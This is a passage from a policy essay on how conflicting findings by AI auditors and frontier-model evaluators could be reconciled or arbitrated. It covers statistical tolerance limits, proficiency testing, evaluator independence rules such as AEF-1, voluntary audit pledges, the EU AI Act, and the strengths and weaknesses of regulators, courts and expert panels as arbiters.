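The shared limit was too tight for the difficult material, so the parties were paying umpires to investigate ordinary measurement error. For the cleaner material, it was loose enough that some real differences fell within it.

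AI auditors could set a limit in the same way. If two auditors each test 500 random cases and the failure rate is about 10%, sampling error alone will usually keep their results within four points of each other. With 100 cases each, that range widens to eight points. A six-point gap would therefore justify an umpire if they had tested 500 cases each, but not if they had tested 100. They would also need an equivalent of the sealed sample, such as a frozen copy of the model or the original decision log, because an umpire who tests a later version can't tell which auditor was right about the version they tested.

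The comparison with gold assays doesn't apply when auditors disagree about which question to answer. An umpire can settle a dispute between a mine and a refiner because both want to know how much gold is in the bar. ProPublica and Northpointe were asking different questions, so an umpire who recalculated their figures would have found both roughly correct.

An umpire decides one dispute at a time, after it has arisen. Proficiency testing checks laboratories beforehand. An organiser sends the same prepared sample to many laboratories and compares each result, x, with a reference value, X:

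z = (x − X) / σ,

where σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 is a failure.

For AI auditors, the sample could be a synthetic hiring log with a known disadvantage built into it. Suppose the organiser builds a log with an impact ratio of 0.78 across all applicants and sets σ at 0.01. Boyd drops the incomplete forms and gets 0.82, which gives a score of 4. Repeating the exercise with several logs would show whether Boyd habitually makes tools look fairer than they are. The scores would also depend on the organiser's view that incomplete forms belong in the population, so the organiser needs to state the estimand as carefully as any auditor.

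Routine disputes can provide similar information. *Precision and Bias For Settlements* recommends that mines and smelters monitor the differences between their assays over time, and notes that statistical quality control can reduce the need for umpires. A two-point gap between auditors in one audit may be chance, but an auditor who scores two points lower than the other in 20 consecutive audits has a bias that needs explaining.

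### What can go wrong with these procedures

Averaging can replace a correct result with a wrong one. In Murray's data, Asahi's laboratory won 80% of the umpire decisions on the difficult material and 86% on the cleaner material, though Murray works for Asahi and disputed lots may not be typical. If the laboratory was also more accurate on the lots that never reached an umpire, averaging moved those settlements away from the true value. The error is small when the limit for averaging is narrow. But if auditors A and B averaged 12% and 3%, they would report 7.5%, and a regulator with a maximum of 10% would pass a system that A may have been right to fail. Auditors should average only small differences between measurements of the same thing, and investigate the rest.

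A shared protocol can also lead every team to miss the same error, such as the misnamed file in the institutes' agent tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by using the same estimand and scoring rules but letting at least one team write its own code and tasks. Proficiency tests with planted faults also help, although they can only include faults that someone has already thought of.

Preregistration does not suit red-teaming well, because testers attack a system to find its weaknesses and change tactics as they learn. A tester who had to list every attack in advance would miss the best ones. Aczel and colleagues accept that a fixed plan can defeat the purpose of exploratory work, and suggest letting analysts explore blinded, simulated or partial data instead. Ferrante and colleagues used about a third of their brain-scan data to refine their methods and kept the rest for the final test.

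Red-teamers can divide their work in the same way, first exploring freely, then writing down the attack that worked and measuring its success rate on new cases. Someone who reports only that an attack is possible doesn't need a preregistered plan, because another tester can try it. A claim to have found no weaknesses is harder to check, and it means little unless the testers state how long they tried and with what tools.

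These procedures take time, and AI companies replace their models quickly. The consciousness researchers published their protocol in February 2023 and their results in April 2025. An AI audit that took that long would be mostly of historical interest. But the cheaper procedures are much faster. The three institutes ran their tests, compared code and corrected their scores within about two months. Computing costs can also be low. Zhang and Chu estimate that a million decisions by their smaller language model cost about $42 with standard 32-bit arithmetic and $12 in the 8-bit format. Tests of agents cost more, especially if people have to read the transcripts. Auditors should therefore reserve umpires and joint experiments for disagreements that remain after they exchange code and that could change a decision.

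### Conflicts about values

Some auditors will still disagree after they have corrected every mistake and run each other's methods. Suppose they agree on how a fraud detector performs at two cut-offs. The strict one blocks 45 honest customers and misses 10 frauds, and the lenient one blocks 20 honest customers and misses 20 frauds. The strict cut-off catches 10 more frauds but also blocks 25 more honest customers, so it is better only if missing a fraud is worse than blocking 2.5 honest customers. The auditors can calculate that ratio from their results, but they can't settle by testing whether missing a fraud is that much worse.

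The COMPAS dispute was partly of this kind. Reviewers of biological research that others could misuse have the same difficulty. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) considers what to do if independent groups reach radically different conclusions about how to manage a project's risks, even after discussion and feedback from the researchers. It suggests better deliberation and shared background information for disagreements about how likely or serious a harm is. For other disagreements, it suggests aligning the reviewers' standards for how much risk to tolerate. Those standards are a policy decision, and reviewers will keep disagreeing if they are left to set them separately.

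Auditors who agree that an audit is inconclusive can still disagree about values. Ames, Boyd and Cole could all agree that 200 applications are too few to judge the hiring tool, yet disagree about whether the employer should keep using it while more data come in. One might want evidence of harm before withdrawing a useful tool, while another might not want it to reject anyone else until it has been shown to be fair. A larger sample would shorten the wait, but someone still has to decide which applicants should bear the risk in the meantime.

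## Who could settle a dispute between auditors

When auditors disagree about a hiring tool, the employer decides which conclusion to accept, and a regulator or court may later overrule it. For frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, the developer makes most of the decisions, including who examines the model, what they see and how much they can publish. If two evaluators disagree, no outside body is responsible for deciding which one is right.

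### What outside evaluators see and publish

METR, which ran the trial of coding tools, also evaluates models before and after release. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and published a summary on 1 September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

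A second evaluator with the same ten days could repeat METR's own tests. Checking the 212 scores would mean rerunning the benchmarks, which would need much more access.

METR had that kind of access for an assessment it published in November. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

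Readers can check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

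A second evaluator could already disagree with METR based on the published figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If another evaluator saw that evidence and interpreted it differently, the public would have two conflicting verdicts and could not find out why they differed.

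METR questioned one of Anthropic's judgements in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR can publish its doubts but can't make Anthropic act on them.

Anyone who wants to challenge an evaluator's findings usually starts with less access than the evaluator had. Developers often deny full access to groups that have no relationship with them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. Many assessors are also small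 enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund to prevent this.

Government institutes don't need the developers' money. Other evaluators could repeat the institutes' joint tests of Llama because anyone can download the model, but a closed model stays on servers that the developer controls. UK AISI expects the institute network's best-practice guidance to make evaluations more comparable. That should help evaluators work out why they disagree, but the network does not decide who is right.

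### Auditors hired under the White House accord

In September 2026 six American companies signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (TNW, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

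The accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the consequence. If one company's auditor reports that its controls work and another company's auditor reports that its controls don't, readers won't know whether the companies or the audits differ.

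Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the company's response. This committee is the nearest thing to a judge if the auditor and the company's safety team disagree. It could see all the evidence, but its members owe their duties to the company, and outsiders might never learn about the disagreement.

### Findings that nobody has to answer

Companies also decide what to do about the findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

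Companies may not have ignored all 154 findings. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed the fault would count as having done nothing. Some companies may also have thought the finding was wrong, and without a public answer, an outsider can't tell whether a company disputed a finding or neglected it.

Governments did little about adverse findings either. Casper and colleagues looked for policy effects from a wider set of 211 findings and documented some for 40, but only one case involved binding action.

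### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for changing this. Brundage runs an institute devoted to AI auditing. The paper proposes that private auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to confidential material, such as training records, model internals and staff interviews. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside it even if the model is never released.

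One proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. It describes level 1 as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2 adds more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

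Labels like these would explain some conflicts. If a level 1 audit found no problem and a level 2 audit found one, the second auditor may have seen more. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. That would stop people from comparing verdicts on different versions of a model. Two level 2 auditors could still disagree about the same version, and the levels wouldn't help settle that dispute.

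Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships and waiting for a period before moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public might get only a redacted version of the report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full text.

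They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would deal well with careless or dishonest work, but inspectors check whether an auditor followed the standards, and two auditors can follow them and still disagree. Ames and Boyd would both pass an inspection if the standards did not cover incomplete forms.

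Other proposals focus on who chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes one organisation to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. Several American proposals would instead have the state set safety goals and license private verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this would let a developer pick its own verifier. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

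Two insurers can disagree about an AI system's risk without anyone having to rule between them, because the one that sees more risk can quote a higher premium. But insurers learn to price risks from past losses, and there are few of those for a new kind of catastrophe. A disaster could also cost more than the insurer could pay, which would weaken its reason to be careful.

### AEF-1 and its critic

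The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written rules for individual evaluations. Transluce, an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, which published the rules as the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 includes a checklist and covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its conditions include that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

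If two evaluators disagreed, their completed checklists could show that one had closer ties to the company or saw less of the evidence. That would help readers decide how much to trust each of them, though it would not reveal which verdict was correct.

Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to settle such a dispute. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he described in late November a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applied a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He did not accuse particular evaluators of distorting their findings.

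People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and was not reassured. In a second post, on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, listed several loopholes:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. It doesn't cover a job they left last month, past consulting or a pending job offer.
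- The ban on control applies to the company under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the rival held.
- No question on the checklist would catch shares that an evaluator had given to a sibling.
- Evaluators may soften their findings because they want the company to invite them back.
- The charities that fund evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

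The first loophole is the clearest, and the Forum could easily close it. Scientific journals routinely ask about recent interests, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks about the previous 48 months. He also points out that one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the checklist's question was still "No". His source is METR's list of disclosures, so in this case METR told readers more than the question required.

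Control by a rival would be especially damaging in a dispute. If an evaluator controlled by OpenAI contradicted one controlled by Anthropic, each company could dismiss the verdict of the other's evaluator. In Bak-Coleman's example, OpenAI chose Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested, as one of its assessors, but he acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

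The AI Evaluator Forum had already asked for more in an open letter in September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also from the Forum, says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator that works inside such companies, which would rule out control by a rival developer. It also says that evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. Companies could redact findings only for limited reasons and for a limited time.

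The letter also asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ, both from one another and from those of the company's staff. Of these proposals, this one deals most directly with conflicting findings, though it would reveal a disagreement without resolving it.

No disclosure rule can fix the fourth loophole, because an evaluator has a reason to please a company that can refuse it access next time. That will remain true unless the law gives the evaluator a right to future access.

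### What the law requires

The European Commission comes closest to having such a right. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through an API (the connection that software uses to send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules from early 2026 specified that this includes the model's weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft, partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

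The Commission could use those powers to repeat another evaluator's work on a closed model, which a rival evaluator usually can't do. But the Act does not require it to reconcile two evaluators' findings. The EU's code of practice for these models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The Commission has also been working on who should count as an evaluator, and its AI Office held a workshop on the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

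For high-risk systems that need a notified body's approval, the Act tries to prevent conflicting verdicts by requiring a company to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops companies from collecting several verdicts and using the best, but it also means there will seldom be a second opinion to expose a mistake. Companies can appeal against a notified body's decision, but they have no reason to do so when a system is wrongly approved, which is the bigger worry.

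American law requires less. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, required large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but did not require them to hire any. The federal accord is voluntary. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that proposed mandatory testing through the Department of Energy, which would have given that department much of the power to decide.

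Current proposals differ on who should do the testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for licensed verifiers, a single testing organisation, government approval before release and evaluators embedded in companies. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy warn in a companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that there is little agreement about the key risks and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. A law that requires an audit without specifying the question the audit should answer is therefore likely to produce conflicting answers.

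### When one public body rechecked another

New York City's hiring law provides a rare example of one public body checking another's findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of that enforcement. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies as the department and found far more possible violations.

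Both bodies were checking whether employers had followed the law, for example by publishing a bias audit. They were not deciding whether any tool was biased. Compliance should be one of the easier questions to agree on, because the rules are written down and much of the evidence is on employers' websites.

The review was possible because the Comptroller had authority to examine the department's work and did not depend on the city for the job. But the Comptroller cannot fine an employer, and these are still only possible violations unless the department or a court confirms them.

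A second body could recheck a random sample of the first body's cases instead of redoing them all. If it rechecked 30 and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the first body was wrong in fewer than about 10% of cases. If it found ten mistakes, the first body would need to review the rest. Regular checks like this would be much cheaper than waiting for two auditors to disagree in public, but they can't fix a law that covers too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks New York's law was too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

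### Candidates for the deciding role

Five kinds of institution could rule on a conflict between auditors. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong, if the law lets it demand records and models | Depends on whether it can hire specialists | Moderate | Doesn't need the company's money, but faces political pressure |
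| Standards body | Usually none in a particular case | Strong on methods | Slow | Industry experts may dominate its committees |
| Court | Strong, because it can order disclosure | Relies on expert witnesses | Slow | Strong |
| Professional association | Limited to what its members can share | Strong on auditing practice | Moderate | Weak, if its members pay for it |
| Standing expert panel | Only what a law or contract grants | Strong | Fast, if the panel already exists | Depends on who appoints and pays it |

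Courts are the most independent of the five, but too slow for most disputes about AI models. QCS waited 17 months for the Tesla data after suing, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period. Judges also have to choose between experts each side has hired, which can recreate the original dispute. Courts are better suited to deciding who may see the evidence and to hearing appeals from whoever rules first.

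A standards body could set rules before a dispute begins, such as how auditors should treat incomplete forms. But it can't foresee every choice auditors will face, and the federal hiring guidelines allowed Ames, Boyd and Cole to reach different verdicts.

Professional associations can train auditors and expel bad ones, but they also have a reason to protect their members. Accounting is a discouraging precedent. American auditors of listed companies largely regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

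That leaves the regulator and the expert panel. A company can ignore a panel's requests, whereas a regulator can compel it to hand over a model and its logs. But the regulator may not have people who can find an error in an agent's transcripts, and a panel could have them ready. The EU has begun to combine the two through the AI Act, which provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Commission and alert it to serious risks.

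Under this arrangement, the panel could use the regulator's powers to examine the evidence and report which differences came from mistakes, which from settings and which from definitions. It would correct the mistakes and say which settings matched the way people use the system. The regulator would choose the definition and the acceptable level of risk, because these are policy questions, and would have to give its reasons. Either side could appeal to a court. The whole process would be slow, but the panel could finish the technical part in weeks if both auditors had kept their code and logs.

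### The case against a single arbiter

Any final arbiter will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes will spread further than an ordinary auditor's. NHTSA's 40% figure circulated for two years largely because it came from the government. If several competing auditors had published estimates with their data, one bad calculation would have mattered less.

A single arbiter would also be easier to influence than ten auditors, because a company could concentrate its lobbying and job offers there. Governments have their own interests too. The US centre that tested DeepSeek V4 now has a duty to help ensure American dominance of international standards, so a Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept it as neutral.

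Using several arbiters reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three panels each reach the right answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90,

or 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Evaluators who trained together, share funders and use the same test software would probably be closer to the second case. A regulator that appoints three panels should therefore draw them from different fields, and let at least one build its own tests.

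Many disagreements don't need a ruling. The US and UK reading scores for Llama were both useful, and an arbiter that made one of them official would have hidden the effect of the prompt from buyers. A premature ruling can also discourage the research that would settle the matter. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's data three years after the dispute began, and might not have looked if an authority had already ruled.

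But regulators can't always leave a question open. If one auditor reports that a model can help attackers break into power stations and another reports that it can't, the regulator still has to allow the release or stop it. It could publish the overruled auditor's reasons beside its decision and set a date to review that decision. If the model then caused the harm that auditor had predicted, or years passed without any sign of it, the next panel would know whose methods to trust more.
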